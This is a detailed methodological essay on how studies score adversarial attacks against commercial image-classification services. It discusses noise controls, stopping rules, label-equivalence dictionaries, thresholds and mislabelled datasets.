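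Suppose a sample showed that 20 percent of the clean responses behind the *StyLess* results were wrong. Among the other 80 percent, the new method's success rate could then be from 81.5 to 100 percent, and the older method's from 69.5 to 94.5 percent. These ranges overlap, so the published totals alone would not prove that the new method is better at changing correct answers. It probably is, since there is no obvious reason for all its extra successes to fall on images that the service had already got wrong. Publishing the clean and attacked responses would show whether it is.

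### Changes that no attacker caused

A label can also change because of harmless processing. Researchers often crop and shrink photographs to the size their surrogates accept, commonly 224 by 224 pixels, and may compress the result when they save it. If the clean prediction comes from the original photograph and the attacked image is a small, compressed copy, either the attack or the processing could have changed the label. Researchers can avoid this problem by putting the clean image through the same steps, saving it in the same format, and using the service's answer to that copy as the reference.

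Random noise presents a similar problem, because a classifier may change its answer after any disturbance of a given size, even one that nobody designed to deceive it. In a laboratory test of defences, Guo, Li and colleagues found that an ordinary ImageNet classifier was 76.5 percent accurate on unattacked images. Its accuracy fell to 64.7 percent when they added random noise to the input, and to 68.2 percent when they smoothed the images instead.

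A drop of 11.8 percentage points means the noise changed the label on at least 11.8 percent of the images, and probably more, because some wrong answers would have changed too. Under the prediction-change rule, anyone who added this noise could have reported a success rate of at least 11.8 percent without designing an attack. The typical size of the noise was about 10 brightness levels out of 255. Cai and colleagues allowed changes of up to 12 levels on Google, and Li and colleagues allowed up to 16. The comparison is approximate because the noise will have changed some pixels by more than those limits.

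These numbers come from one network with 1,000 exclusive labels, and Google's rate could be higher or lower. A broad label such as "dog" may stay the same under noise that would change one breed to another, but a service with thousands of overlapping labels produces more near ties. It is better to measure the rate on the service itself by adding random noise to each clean image, within the same limit as the attack, and scoring the responses by the same rule. If noise alone scored 12 percent, an attack success rate of 91 percent would still be impressive, but a rate of 20 percent would not.

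The control is most informative when the researcher compares the effects of the attack and the noise on each image. If the attack changes the label on 60 images and noise changes it on 15, the attack may have been necessary for 45 to 60 images, depending on how many changed under both. Counting the images that changed under the attack but not under noise removes this ambiguity.

Some services may give different answers to the same file. Guo, Li and colleagues propose PuriDefense, which sends different patches of an image through randomly chosen filters before the classifier receives it. They designed it for commercial services, but their Google experiment only simulated its use there. If a company adopted such a random defence, sending the same clean image twice could produce two different top labels, so the prediction-change rate could be above zero even without an attack. Querying each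 clean image several times would reveal this.

The service may also change between the clean query and the attacked one. After an update like the one that added more than 600 labels to Rekognition, a photograph previously labelled "dog" might come back as "basenji", and a researcher comparing this with the saved answer would record a success even if the image had not been altered. A company could also withdraw labels. If it replaced "man" and "woman" with "person", every saved clean prediction with one of the old labels at the top would be out of date, and the apparent success rate on portraits could rise sharply.

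Sending the clean image in the same session as the attacked one largely prevents this. For a long query attack, the researcher can send the clean image again at the end and set the result aside if the two clean answers differ. This check also catches temporary faults and random variation, but it doesn't show what caused the difference.

Controls like these cost little. Guo, Gardner et al. and Li et al. both give Google's price at the time as $1.50 per 1,000 queries. Sending 100 clean images ten times each would have cost $1.50. Sending 50 noisy versions of each would have cost $7.50, the same as a full 5,000-query run of SimBA on a single image.

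Same-session queries do not help when comparing results from different years. Cai and colleagues compared their 2.9 queries with the 8 that Huang and Zhang had reported about three years earlier on a different set of images. Google's classifier may have become easier or harder to attack in the meantime, so part of the difference could come from the service rather than the attack. The only way to check is to run both attacks again side by side.

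### When the scoring rule also stops the attack

Researchers can use the saved responses from a transfer attack to rescore it under a different success rule. This rarely works for a query attack, because the rule usually determines when the attack stops. BASES, for instance, stops as soon as a query succeeds.

The invented example below shows the service's response at four points in an attack on a photograph of a basenji, and whether the attack would count as successful under each rule by that point.

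| Queries | Response (scores in percent) | Top label changed | "Dog" out of top five | Original top three gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Dog 95, Mammal 93, Carnivore 90, Tail 71, Grass 64 | no | no | no |
| 20 | Mammal 94, Dog 93, Carnivore 90, Tail 71, Grass 64 | yes | no | no |
| 400 | Fox 81, Mammal 80, Carnivore 79, Tail 70, Grass 64, Dog 58 | yes | yes | no |
| 3,000 | Toy 77, Grass 66, Tail 61 | yes | yes | yes |

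With a limit of 500 queries, the attack succeeds after 20 queries under the top-label rule and after 400 under the "dog" rule, but fails under the top-three rule. The attack, image and service are the same in each case, so the choice of rule alone changes both the success rate and the number of queries. After 400 queries the service labels the dog a fox, but the attack still fails under the top-three rule because a fox is also a mammal and a carnivore.

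Re-scoring the saved images by a stricter rule tends to underestimate what an attack could have achieved, because the attack stopped as soon as it met the looser rule. Under the top-label rule, for example, the attack stops at 20 queries and saves an image that the service still labels "Mammal" and "Dog". A reviewer would correctly say that the attack had done no harm, but it would have produced "Fox" if it had continued.

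Going from a strict rule to a looser one is easier, but only if the researcher kept every response. Any image that passed the top-three test must have passed the top-label test at the same point or earlier. Without the intermediate responses, we don't know how much earlier, or whether some images that failed had a different top label for a while and then lost it.

Stopping at the first changed label also gives a query attack more chances to record a false success. Suppose that 10 of 100 images have two nearly tied top labels, and that each query has a 10 percent chance of reversing them for reasons unrelated to the attack's progress. A transfer attack, which sends one attacked version of each image, will record about one false success. A query attack that can send 50 versions of each image will almost certainly see the labels reverse on all ten, and it will stop and report a success each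 time.

A noise control for a query attack needs the same number of attempts and the same stopping rule as the attack. One noisy query per image is a fair control for a transfer attack but would be far too lenient here. It also helps to send the final attacked image several more times and count a success only if the classifier usually returns the new label.

The average number of queries also needs care because it depends on how a paper treats failures. Li and colleagues point out that an average over only the successful images is misleading for attacks with low success rates. Such an attack may succeed quickly on a few easy images and reach the query limit on the rest. They report averages for both the successes and all images in their laboratory tests, but only for the successes on Google.

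Cai and colleagues' average of 2.9 queries also appears to leave out the failures. They ran BASES for at most 50 queries per image. If that limit applied on Google, the nine failures used 450 queries in total, or 4.5 for each of the 100 images, so the average of 2.9 can only cover the 91 successes. Including the failures would raise it to about 7.1 queries per image, which is still very few.

Huang and Zhang correct for differences in success rate with a formula. If sᵢ is an attack's success rate, qᵢ its average number of queries on successful images, Q the query limit and s* the best success rate of any attack in the comparison, the adjusted average is

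[(s* − sᵢ)Q + sᵢqᵢ] / s*.

In effect, the formula adds the full query limit to an attack's total for each success it has fewer than the best attack. In the Google test, TREMBA succeeded on 90 percent of the images. Another attack succeeded on 60 percent, with a reported average of 167 queries. If each of its successes had taken a single query, the formula would give (0.3 × 500 + 0.6 × 1) / 0.9, or about 167. Assuming the paper adjusted the Google results in the same way as the others, this attack needed about one query per success, and nearly all of the 167 comes from its failures.

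A different success rule would have changed which images counted as failures, and so the query averages too. To compare two query attacks, a researcher therefore has to run both with the same rule, limit and treatment of failures. A graph of the success rate against the number of queries is more useful than a single average, a point made in several of these papers.

### Choosing images that an unknown taxonomy "correctly classified"

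Cai and colleagues chose their 100 images from a set of 1,000 labeled, ImageNet-like pictures, keeping only pictures that Google had classified correctly. They also describe Google's label set as very different from ImageNet's and largely unknown to them. The main text does not explain how they decided that a response was correct, or how many of the 1,000 pictures passed. They could have judged correctness in at least three ways, and the 91 percent has a different meaning under each.

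Requiring Google's top label to match the ImageNet name would exclude a basenji that Google calls "dog", along with every other picture that gets a true but broader label. The remaining pictures would have a specific top label, often with a broader one scoring almost as high. A small change to the picture could put the broader label first and count as a successful attack, which would inflate the success rate. But these pictures may also be unusually clear and therefore harder to attack, so we can't tell whether the selection would raise or lower the rate overall.

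Alternatively, they might have accepted a picture if the ImageNet name appeared anywhere among the labels Google returned, usually ten. The label that qualified the picture could then differ from the top label, which the success rule follows. Suppose Google had labelled the baseball "Sports", "Sphere" and "Baseball", in that order, as Rekognition did. The picture would qualify because of "Baseball". If the attack then moved "Baseball" to first place, the top label would change, and the rule would count a more precise answer as a successful attack.

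Or they might have read the responses and accepted any that described the picture correctly. This is the most sensible method for 100 images, and it would remove most cases in which an attack corrects a mistake. But people would then have judged the answers after all, and other researchers would need to know the standard they used to repeat the selection.

The prediction-change rule does not require this selection, so a researcher could attack 100 random pictures. Selecting pictures with correct clean responses is still worthwhile, because it makes a changed label more likely to be a mistake. But readers can interpret the result only if the paper states what counted as correct, how many pictures were rejected, and whether the label that made the clean response correct remained in the response after the attack.

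## Translating dataset labels into the classifier's labels

An attack can change a classifier's answer without making it wrong. To score answers as right or wrong, a researcher can use an equivalence dictionary, which matches each dataset label to the classifier's labels that mean the same thing. In a 2022 study, Mao and colleagues compiled one each for Google Cloud Vision, Amazon's Rekognition, Alibaba's Aliyun and Baidu Cloud. The services have changed since then, so the study's success rates only describe them as they were, but researchers still use the idea. *Everywhere Attack* (2025), for example, treats labels with similar meanings as the same when it scores attacks on Google Cloud Vision.

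### Building the dictionary

Mao and colleagues sent each service their 200 clean images, 20 from each of ten ImageNet classes. They read every label the services returned for a class and picked out the relevant ones by hand. This gives a set M_c of accepted labels for each service and each class c.

Presentation slides by Mao and colleagues show part of two entries. The one for "engine" accepts "Motor", "Motorcycle", "Engine", "Van", "Car" and "Race Car", among others. The one for "baseball" includes "Baseball Glove", "Baseball", "Baseball Bat", "Team Sport" and "Athlete". An entry can also contain words in another language, such as the Chinese word for "microphone".

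If the service has no suitable label for a class, the set is empty and the researcher has to leave the class out. *HAPI* (2022), a dataset of answers from commercial services, drops the label "night" from one collection of pictures because no service had it. Google's current documentation shows the label "Night" on a street scene, so either Google added it later or the researchers missed it.

A program can also translate the labels, usually in the opposite direction. It represents the classifier's answer and each dataset label as lists of numbers that capture their meaning, then picks the dataset label closest to the answer. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) tests this on models that answer in words and sometimes name something outside the list they were given. Mapping these answers to the nearest label, instead of marking them wrong,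 raised the measured accuracy of one model, LLaVA-OneVision, from 43.4 to 52.7 percent. The translation rule alone changed the score by nine points, without any attack. But the nearest label can be a bad translation. If a service answers "dog", the program has to pick one ImageNet class, and the choice of breed may be arbitrary.

### Choosing a score threshold

A service may return an accepted label with a very low score, so Mao and colleagues also set a threshold, σ, and ignored labels that scored at or below it. They wanted to exclude as many low-scoring labels as possible without losing much accuracy on clean images. After measuring accuracy at different thresholds, they chose 50 percent for AWS and Google and 10 percent for Alibaba and Baidu.

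A response R then matches class c if at least one accepted label scores above the threshold:

R matches c if and only if there is a pair (l, s) in R with l ∈ M_c and s > σ,

where l is a label and s its score. This rule supplies the acceptability relation A(R, t) that replaced the equality test. The picture for which Rekognition ranked "Baseball" third now counts as correct, because that label is on the list and scores above 50. Its rank makes no difference.

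The 50 percent threshold may have excluded very few labels, since Rekognition's default cut-off is 55 percent and Google's appears to be near 50. Unless Mao and colleagues lowered Rekognition's cut-off, any accepted label in its response counted as a match. The 10 percent threshold probably excluded more, because it applied to the low-scoring labels from Alibaba and Baidu.

Using separate thresholds is fairer than applying 50 percent everywhere, but it doesn't put the scores on a common scale. An attack that lowers an accepted label's score from 60 to 40 percent counts as a success on Google but a failure on Alibaba. Mao and colleagues accept that the thresholds affect comparisons between services, but argue that their other conclusions, such as which attack algorithms work best, are unaffected.

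The choice of threshold can change which attack ranks higher if the attacks lower scores in different ways. Suppose attack A lowers the accepted label's score from 90 to 45 percent on every image, while attack B removes the label from 20 percent of the images and leaves its score at 90 percent on the rest. At a threshold of 50 percent, A succeeds on every image and B on 20 percent of them. At a threshold of 40 percent, A never succeeds and B still succeeds on 20 percent. Anyone with the saved responses can check for such reversals by scoring them at several thresholds, though not below the service's own cut-off.

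Mao and colleagues also argue that real customers would use the threshold because they want a few reliable labels. This seems right for customers who filter by score, but someone who searches the whole response for a particular word would need a different rule.

### Two rates for the same attacked image

Mao and colleagues report two rates, both as shares of the attacked images sent to the service. The misclassification rate is the share whose response does not match the dataset label. The matching rate is the share whose response matches the target label, which here means whatever label the surrogate gave the attacked image, so the attacker need not have chosen it in advance.

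One of their slides shows a response to a picture from the class "keyboard", with scores of 91 percent for "cat", 89 for "computer keyboard" and 80 for "computer monitor". If the picture had been an attacked image that the surrogate labelled "cat", it would count toward the matching rate but not the misclassification rate, because the response still includes "computer keyboard". If the response had not included "computer keyboard", the image would count toward both rates. If the service had returned only "toy", the image would count only toward the misclassification rate.

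The two rates therefore can't be added together, and neither sets a limit on the other. The table gives the averages for the object task and the results of a second experiment on labelling faces as male or female.

| Service | Threshold (objects) | Misclassification rate | Matching rate | Female labelled male | Male labelled female |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 50% | 23.2% | 10.0% | not tested | not tested |
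| Baidu | 10% | 19.3% | 2.9% | 6.9% | 11.7% |
| AWS | 50% | 7.1% | 3.8% | 2.8% | 3.6% |
| Aliyun | 10% | 6.4% | 9.7% | 8.2% | 4.9% |

On Aliyun the matching rate is higher than the misclassification rate, so at least 3.3 percent of the attacked images, about a third of all the matches, must have matched the target label while still matching the dataset label. Aliyun may have returned a separate label for each class for some of these images, and a single label that the dictionary accepts for both classes for others. The second case could happen if "Car" were listed under "engine" and also under some kind of vehicle.

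The study used 180 combinations of surrogate and attack algorithm, but the averages cover only those with ResNet surrogates, a common family of neural networks. Judging by the number of observations in the regression, that leaves 162 combinations, or 32,400 attacked images per service. Mao and colleagues describe the averages as what an inexperienced attacker could expect after picking a combination at random.

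They discourage readers from using these numbers to compare the services, because they tested only a few classes and scored them with a handmade dictionary. The warning is justified, since a slightly stricter dictionary for Google than for Aliyun would by itself make Google look more vulnerable. Yet the paper also concludes that a service with higher clean accuracy can be easier to attack. This conclusion also compares services, and both clean accuracy and measured vulnerability depend on the dictionary and the threshold.

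The gender task needs almost no translation between labels. Mao and colleagues took 200 faces from the Adience dataset, half male and half female, and left out Google because its service did not classify gender. The other three services used different response formats, but each response could be reduced to the label with the higher score. With only two labels, a wrong answer is always the other label, so the misclassification and matching rates are the same. Mao and colleagues instead separated the errors into males classified as female and females classified as male.

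AWS had the lowest error rate in both directions, and differences in translation can't explain that. The order of Aliyun and Baidu depended on the direction of the error, which a single ranking would have hidden even with the labels settled.

### Dictionaries that are too narrow or too broad

In Proposition 1, Mao and colleagues state how a bad dictionary biases the two rates. If the dictionary omits some of the acceptable labels for a class and adds no others, the measured misclassification rate is too high and the matching rate too low. If it includes all the acceptable labels plus some unacceptable ones, the misclassification rate is too low and the matching rate too high.

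An image counts as misclassified when none of the labels above the threshold is in M. If M is a subset of D, a response with no label from D has none from M either, so the count includes every real misclassification. It also wrongly includes responses whose only acceptable labels are missing from M. For a target label, the same omissions cause real matches to be missed. The measured rates might still be exactly right, because a missing label has no effect if another accepted label always appears with it.

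In an invented example, after an attack on 100 photographs of baseballs, 50 responses include "Baseball", 15 others include "Baseball Glove" or "Baseball Bat", 20 more have only "Team Sport" or "Athlete", and 15 have none of these labels. A second attack targets the label "baseball" on 100 photographs of other things, and the corresponding numbers are 4, 2, 9 and 85.

| Labels accepted for "baseball" | Misclassification rate | Matching rate |
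|---|---|---|
| Baseball | 50% | 4% |
| Baseball, Baseball Glove, Baseball Bat | 35% | 6% |
| All of these, plus Team Sport and Athlete | 15% | 15% |

It is not obvious which row is right, because the dictionary has only one entry for the whole class. "Athlete" is a true label for a photograph of a pitcher holding a ball but a false one for a photograph of a ball lying on a table. The entry for "engine" has the same problem. "Car" is a reasonable label for a photograph of an engine under an open bonnet, but if the entry includes "Car", an attack that makes the service miss the engine and still return "Car" will count as a failure.

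Mao and colleagues acknowledge that some of their entries include broader categories, such as "sports" for "baseball". They argue that this does little harm, because the matching rates are all small and most of the misclassification rates are clearly above zero. For misclassification, this is a good argument because broad entries lower the measured rate, so the real rate should be at least as high.

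The argument is weaker for the matching rate because broad entries raise it. Mao and colleagues use their positive matching rates to dispute an earlier finding by Liu and colleagues that targeted attacks almost never transfer. Some of those matches could come from labels such as "Car" and "Athlete" that were already in the response to the clean image. Checking how often the clean images match the same target labels would show whether this happened. *S4ST* (2024) includes this control for Baidu, using a list of equivalents fixed in advance, and reports a matching rate of zero on clean images.

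Publishing the list of accepted labels also helps readers interpret success rates. *Minimizing Maximum Model Discrepancy for Transferable Black-box Targeted Attacks* (2022) prints the accepted labels beside its results on Google Cloud Vision. For the target label "parachute", it accepts only "Parachute", and its attack succeeded on 23 percent of 100 images. For "bulldog", it accepts "Dog" and "Companion dog", and the success rate was 61 percent. Bulldogs may just be an easier target, but readers can see that an answer of "Dog" was enough to count as a success.

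Proposition 1 ends by claiming that the bias disappears as the number of acceptable labels missing from the dictionary falls to zero. As the proposition's second case shows, this is true only if the dictionary also contains no unacceptable labels. The proposition also doesn't cover a dictionary that lacks some acceptable labels and includes some unacceptable ones, which is probably the usual situation. The two biases then partly cancel, and the resulting rate could be too high or too low.

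### Testing a dictionary on the images that produced it

Mao and colleagues built the dictionary from the service's responses to the same clean images they later attacked, so good clean accuracy is partly a result of how the dictionary was built. If the person reading the responses accepts at least one label from each, clean accuracy will be 100 percent before any threshold is applied, even if the classifier is poor. Mao and colleagues also chose the thresholds by looking at clean accuracy on the dataset they were using.

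They think the thresholds don't need to work on other data, and they advise researchers who use other classes to repeat the search. That is reasonable if the dictionary is only used to score these 200 images. However, the clean accuracy isn't independent evidence that the dictionary is good. They could have gotten such evidence by building the dictionary from one set of photographs and measuring accuracy on another. They had around 500 images per class, and using 20 more from each would have added 200 queries per service, or 30 cents at the price Google charged in the query-attack studies.

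The other weakness is that the service may return an acceptable label only for attacked images. For example, it might label all 20 clean photographs of a basenji "Dog" and some of the attacked ones "Hound". Those attacked images count as misclassified because "Hound" is not in the dictionary, even though it is acceptable.

Twenty images are too few to find the rarer labels. If a service returns an acceptable label for 2 percent of the pictures in a class, the chance that the label never appears in 20 independent responses is 0.98²⁰, or about 67 percent. But each class has 3,600 attacked images across the 180 settings, so at the same rate the label would appear about 72 times. Each appearance would be wrongly counted as a successful attack unless the service also returned a label already on the accepted list. Attacks may also make unusual labels more common, which would lead to more false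 successes.

Mao and colleagues believe that their procedure missed very few acceptable labels. They could have tested this by collecting every distinct label from the responses scored as misclassified and asking someone to judge whether each was acceptable. The judge shouldn't know which attack or service produced the label. They would then have to add the acceptable labels to the dictionary and use it to rescore both the clean and the attacked responses.

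### Images that had already failed

The paper does not describe removing clean images that the service already misclassified. It calculates the misclassification rate over all attacked images sent, so the rate is a corrupted-instance rate and includes any images the service got wrong before the attack.

Mao and colleagues plot clean accuracy against the threshold and describe the four services as similarly accurate. If each service failed on 5 percent of the clean images and still failed on those images under attack, the conditional success rate would be (23.2 − 5) / 95, or about 19 percent, for Google and about 2 percent for AWS. Google would then look almost nine times as easy to fool as AWS, compared with about three times as easy going by the published averages.

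We can use the weakest attacks to roughly estimate how often each service misclassifies clean images. One of them, DeepFool, searches for the smallest change that fools the surrogate. In the paper's regression, DeepFool's misclassification rate is about five percentage points below the average for all nine algorithms. Subtracting five points from each service's average leaves about 1 percent for Aliyun, 2 percent for AWS, 14 percent for Baidu and 18 percent for Google.

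An image that fails when clean will usually still fail after a tiny change, so Aliyun and AWS probably had very few clean failures. On Google and Baidu, either tiny changes fooled the service on roughly one image in six, or many of the images had already failed when clean. The calculation is inconclusive because it assumes that DeepFool does equally badly relative to the other attacks on every service. A direct count of the clean failures would settle the question.

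Mao and colleagues also ran something close to a noise control, drawing random patterns that raised or lowered every pixel value by 0.1 until one fooled the surrogate or they had tried 1,000. Misclassification rates were 39.1 percent on Google, 36.7 on Baidu, 25.4 on Aliyun and 16.5 on AWS, all well above the averages in the table. The researchers take this as evidence that the total size of a change matters more than the largest change to any one pixel.

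The surrogate helped to select the patterns, so they were not pure noise, but they show that a large misclassification rate does not require a cleverly designed attack. The changes were also large enough that Mao and colleagues could see mild noise in some of the images.

*Towards Understanding and Boosting Adversarial Transferability from a Distribution Perspective* (2022) handles clean failures more explicitly. It also accepts labels with similar meanings on Google Cloud Vision, but it attacks only 500 images that the service originally labelled correctly, so its success rate is conditional on a correct original label.

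*Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (2025) keeps images that were scored as wrong before the attack, but it reports the accuracy on clean images, which was 81.3 percent on Alibaba, 64.3 on Huawei, 48.5 on Baidu and 47.0 on Tencent. MI-FGSM, an established attack, reduced accuracy to 44.8 percent on Alibaba and 24.7 percent on Tencent. Counting every wrong answer as a success would give the attack a success rate of 55 percent on Alibaba and 75 percent on Tencent. Relative to the clean accuracy, however, the losses are almost the same, at 45 and 47 percent. Most of the difference in success rate comes from Tencent's lower accuracy before the attack, either because its classifier made more mistakes or because its labels were harder to translate.

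### When the dataset label is wrong

If a dataset label is wrong, even a perfect dictionary between the dataset's labels and the classifier's will translate it into wrong answers. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff et al., 2020) traces many of ImageNet's errors to the way its creators collected the labels. They searched the web for pictures of a class, then asked people whether each picture contained it. Someone asked only about "passenger car" may accept it for a school bus, although ImageNet has a separate class for school buses. The procedure also gave each picture a single label, even if the picture showed several things.

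Beyer and colleagues asked people to choose among several candidate labels for images in ImageNet's validation set, the 50,000 images that researchers commonly use for testing. They got 57,553 labels for 46,837 images and none for the remaining 3,163. Some classes, such as "laptop" and "notebook", turned out to be practically the same.

In a newer audit, *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled the whole validation set from scratch. They found that about 12 percent of the original labels were wrong, a third of the images showed objects from more than one class, and 3.8 percent showed nothing from any of the 1,000 classes. One photograph labelled "pier" shows a suspension bridge. Another, labelled "Saharan horned viper", shows a sidewinder, which they confirmed by tracing the picture to a wildlife biologist in Utah.

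These audits also contain errors. Volkov and colleagues say their annotators were not wildlife experts. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, compared the two sets of new labels and found that they agree for only 86 percent of the images on whether the original label is right. He counted 11.1 percent of the original labels as wrong under Volkov and colleagues' annotations and 15.7 percent under Beyer and colleagues'.

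Suppose a service correctly returns "Sidewinder" for the mislabelled snake, but the dictionary entry for "Saharan horned viper" does not include that label. The unaltered image already counts as a successful attack. If an attack then changed the answer to "Horned Viper", the service would be wrong, but the attack would count as a failure.

A mislabelled picture can also introduce errors into the dictionary. If the dataset labels a photograph of a suspension bridge "pier", someone compiling the entry for "pier" may see "Suspension Bridge" in a response, check the photograph, and add the label because it is right for that picture. "Suspension Bridge" will then count as correct for every real pier too. "Athlete" may have been added to the entry for "baseball" in a similar way, from photographs that showed players.

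Incomplete dataset labels cause less trouble when a service returns several labels, since the expected one can appear alongside the others. However, accepting a label for any object in the picture can make the test too lenient on the classifier. For example, one photograph labelled "computer mouse" also shows a desk, a keyboard and a mobile phone. If an attack removes "Computer Mouse" from the response but leaves "Desk", the attack would still count as a failure under this rule. A fuller set of dataset labels is more useful here if the researcher checks each object separately.

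Label errors are especially common among images that classifiers get wrong. Guo found that 28 percent of the images misclassified by one ResNet-50 network had wrong labels, as did 61 percent of those misclassified by all 66 classifiers in one group. This is relevant to advice from Mao and colleagues, who found that attacks starting from images the surrogate had already misclassified did at least as well as other attacks in every comparison, and often much better. They suggest that these images lie close to the boundary between two classes, and advise companies to keep a pool of hard images for testing.

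Wrong dataset labels could explain part of the difference, because the surrogate and the service would both be marked wrong for correctly recognising a mislabelled picture. A company that follows the advice should first have someone check the labels in the pool.

We don't know how many of the 200 images in Mao and colleagues' study had wrong labels, because the audits cover only the validation set, which has 50 images per class, and Mao and colleagues drew theirs from about 500 per class. If 12 percent of the labels were wrong, that would be 24 images. Aliyun and AWS misclassified only 6 to 7 percent of the images, too few to include all 24. Either the ten classes had cleaner labels than ImageNet as a whole, or the dictionary's accepted labels included what the mislabelled images really showed.

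Removing clean failures before the attack also removes many mislabelled images, because a service that recognises the object usually won't return anything that matches the wrong label. Some will remain because a dictionary entry is broad. For example, a school bus labelled "passenger car" would stay in the test if the dictionary accepted "Vehicle" for that label. An attack would then succeed only if the service stopped returning "Vehicle", which would be a real mistake for a school bus too.

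## Judging whether a changed label is a mistake in meaning

An equivalence dictionary treats every photograph in a class alike, but a person can judge each response against its picture, without first seeing the classifier's list of labels. Zhao, Dang and Larson (2022) proposed defining a successful attack this way in *The Importance of Image Interpretation*. In their example, an attack on a picture of a mug succeeds if the classifier returns "turnip" but not if it returns "cup". They call the "turnip" result a semantic mismatch, meaning that the returned labels are unrelated in meaning to what the image shows.

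The first version of the paper, *Evaluating Transfer-based Targeted Adversarial Perturbations against Real-World Computer Vision Systems*, came out in June 2022. It used human judgment as a workaround because the attacked classifier's labels were private. The revised version, from December 2022, goes further and argues that researchers should judge adversarial images by meaning rather than by comparing labels.

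### Related labels and true labels

Zhao and colleagues count a returned label as related if it belongs to the broader semantic category of the dataset label. Their example is "dog" for a basenji, which is correct. But the definition also fits "poodle", which belongs to the same broader category and is wrong for a basenji. The definition could mean that the label must name a category containing the pictured object, or only that it must belong to the same category as the object.

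Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues took the wide view in *Query-efficient Black-box Adversarial Examples* (2017), a forerunner of their 2018 paper. They were not interested in an attack that makes a classifier call a tabby cat a "persian cat", although that answer is wrong. The mug is a harder case because people may disagree on whether a mug is a kind of cup, but the wide view accepts "cup" either way.

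A label can also be true of the picture but unrelated to the dataset label. Zhao and colleagues show an attacked photograph whose dataset label is "espresso". Google returned "tableware", "dishware" and "serviceware", which describe the cup holding the coffee but have nothing to do with coffee itself.

| Dataset label | Returned label | True of the picture? | Related to the dataset label? |
|---|---|---|---|
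| basenji | dog | yes | yes |
| tabby cat | Persian cat | no | only on the wide reading |
| espresso | tableware | yes | no |
| mug | turnip | no | no |

An exact comparison of labels counts all four as successful attacks. A judge who asks whether the new label is true would count only the Persian cat and the turnip. A judge who asks whether it is related, on the wide reading, would count only the tableware and the turnip. Both would report a success rate of 50% for these four pictures, but they would disagree about the Persian cat and the tableware.

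The rule also doesn't limit how broad a category may be. "Animal" is true of a basenji, and "object" is true of nearly everything. A service that returns ten labels per picture will often include a very general one, so a judge who accepted any true category would find few mismatches.

Ilyas and colleagues built the wide reading into the attack itself. They started from a photograph that Google Cloud Vision labelled "weapon", "firearm" and other things related to rifles, and tried to minimize

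F*(x) = max { s : (l, s) is in R(x) and l is semantically similar to "gun" },

where R(x) is the response to the image x, l a returned label and s its score. Lowering the score of "firearm" achieves nothing if "weapon" still scores high, so the attack can't succeed by swapping one gun label for another, as it could under the top-label rule. They demonstrated this on one image, and the formula leaves open who or what decides which labels resemble "gun".

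### Irrelevant labels on Clarifai

People have judged the output of commercial classifiers since at least 2016, when Liu, Chen and colleagues published *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*. They chose 100 ImageNet images that five networks all classified correctly, and for each they picked by hand a target label far in meaning from the true one. They made one set of attacked images using VGG-16 and another using an ensemble of four networks, then sent both sets to Clarifai, whose labels were very different from ImageNet's.

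Clarifai's labels for all 100 clean images were correct, according to what the researchers call a subjective measure. By the same measure, 57 percent of the targeted adversarial images made on VGG-16 and 76 percent of those made on the ensemble received labels irrelevant to the true one. Only 2 percent of the VGG-16 images and 18 percent of the ensemble images received labels close to the target.

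The 57 and 76 percent figures show how often targeted attacks also produced an untargeted success, not how often untargeted attacks succeeded. Liu and colleagues also sent Clarifai 200 images from untargeted attacks, but they report only that most of these transferred.

The judgment accepted every clean image, so the clean failure rate was zero and the two figures are also conditional success rates. This is less informative if the judgment was lenient. The paper shows the labels "poodle", "retriever", "loyalty", "sit" and "two" for a clean picture of an Old English sheepdog. The labels for a mongoose include "fox" and "rodent", and those for a broom are "dust", "brick", "rustic", "stone" and "dirty".

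The paper prints only five labels per image, sorted by rarity, so it may leave out common labels that were correct. Even so, accepting the sheepdog suggests the wide reading, and accepting the broom suggests an even looser one, unless a better label is missing from the printed five.

A lenient judgment has the same effect as an overly broad dictionary, so by a stricter standard the figures of 57 and 76 percent may be too low, and those of 2 and 18 percent too high. In the printed examples, the classifier returned "Buddha" and "temple" when the target label was "stupa", a Buddhist monument, and "cherry" and "fruit" when it was "rose hip". Someone who wanted the classifier to name the target would count neither attack as a success.

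Some of the irrelevant labels might have appeared without a designed attack. Liu and colleagues added random noise, about as strong as the changes in their untargeted attacks, to the same 100 images. Each of the five networks still classified more than 66 percent correctly, so noise caused errors on up to a third of the images. They describe this test for their own networks, not for Clarifai. A lenient judge of Clarifai's labels would probably have forgiven many of the errors that noise causes.

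### Four hundred images and one judge

Zhao and colleagues ran a larger test on Google Cloud Vision in 2022 and wrote down their rule. They used the first 400 images of a public set of 1,000, each with a true ImageNet label and a randomly assigned target label. The 400 covered 266 different true labels and 310 different target labels.

All three attacks generated targeted adversarial images using four surrogates at once, changing each pixel by at most 16 brightness levels. They differ in the quantity they optimize. CE uses cross-entropy, a standard measure of classification error. Po+Trip combines two measures of distance, and Logit maximizes the surrogates' raw score for the target label.

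A human judge uploaded each clean image and its three attacked versions to Google's web interface and took screenshots of the results from two services. Label detection returns labels for the whole picture, and object localization names individual objects and marks where they are. Each response contained at most ten labels, all with scores of 50 percent or more. Each set of four images took about four minutes, so the full 3,200 screenshots took about 27 hours.

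An attack counted as an untargeted success if none of the returned labels was related to the dataset label, and as a targeted success if at least one was related to the target label. The table gives the percentage of the 400 images that met each condition. It includes the clean images, to which the judge applied the same rule.

| Service | Success | Clean images | CE | Po+Trip | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
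| Object localization | untargeted | 31.50 | 53.00 | 51.75 | 62.50 |
| Object localization | targeted | 0 | 9.00 | 8.50 | 19.25 |
| Label detection | untargeted | 9.75 | 34.00 | 22.50 | 35.00 |
| Label detection | targeted | 0 | 4.50 | 2.25 | 6.25 |

Of the 400 clean images, 126 already met the condition for an untargeted success on object localization, and 39 did on label detection. Judging labels by meaning therefore doesn't eliminate failures on clean images, even though it always accepts "dog" for a basenji.

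The number of labels explains at least part of the difference between the services. Object localization returned an average of 2.58 labels per clean image and label detection returned 9.98, so label detection had almost four times as many chances to include a related one. Object localization also produced only 192 distinct labels in the whole experiment, compared with 1,333 for label detection, and a service with a small vocabulary may have no related label for an unusual object. Classifier mistakes and wrong dataset labels would increase both services' clean failure rates.

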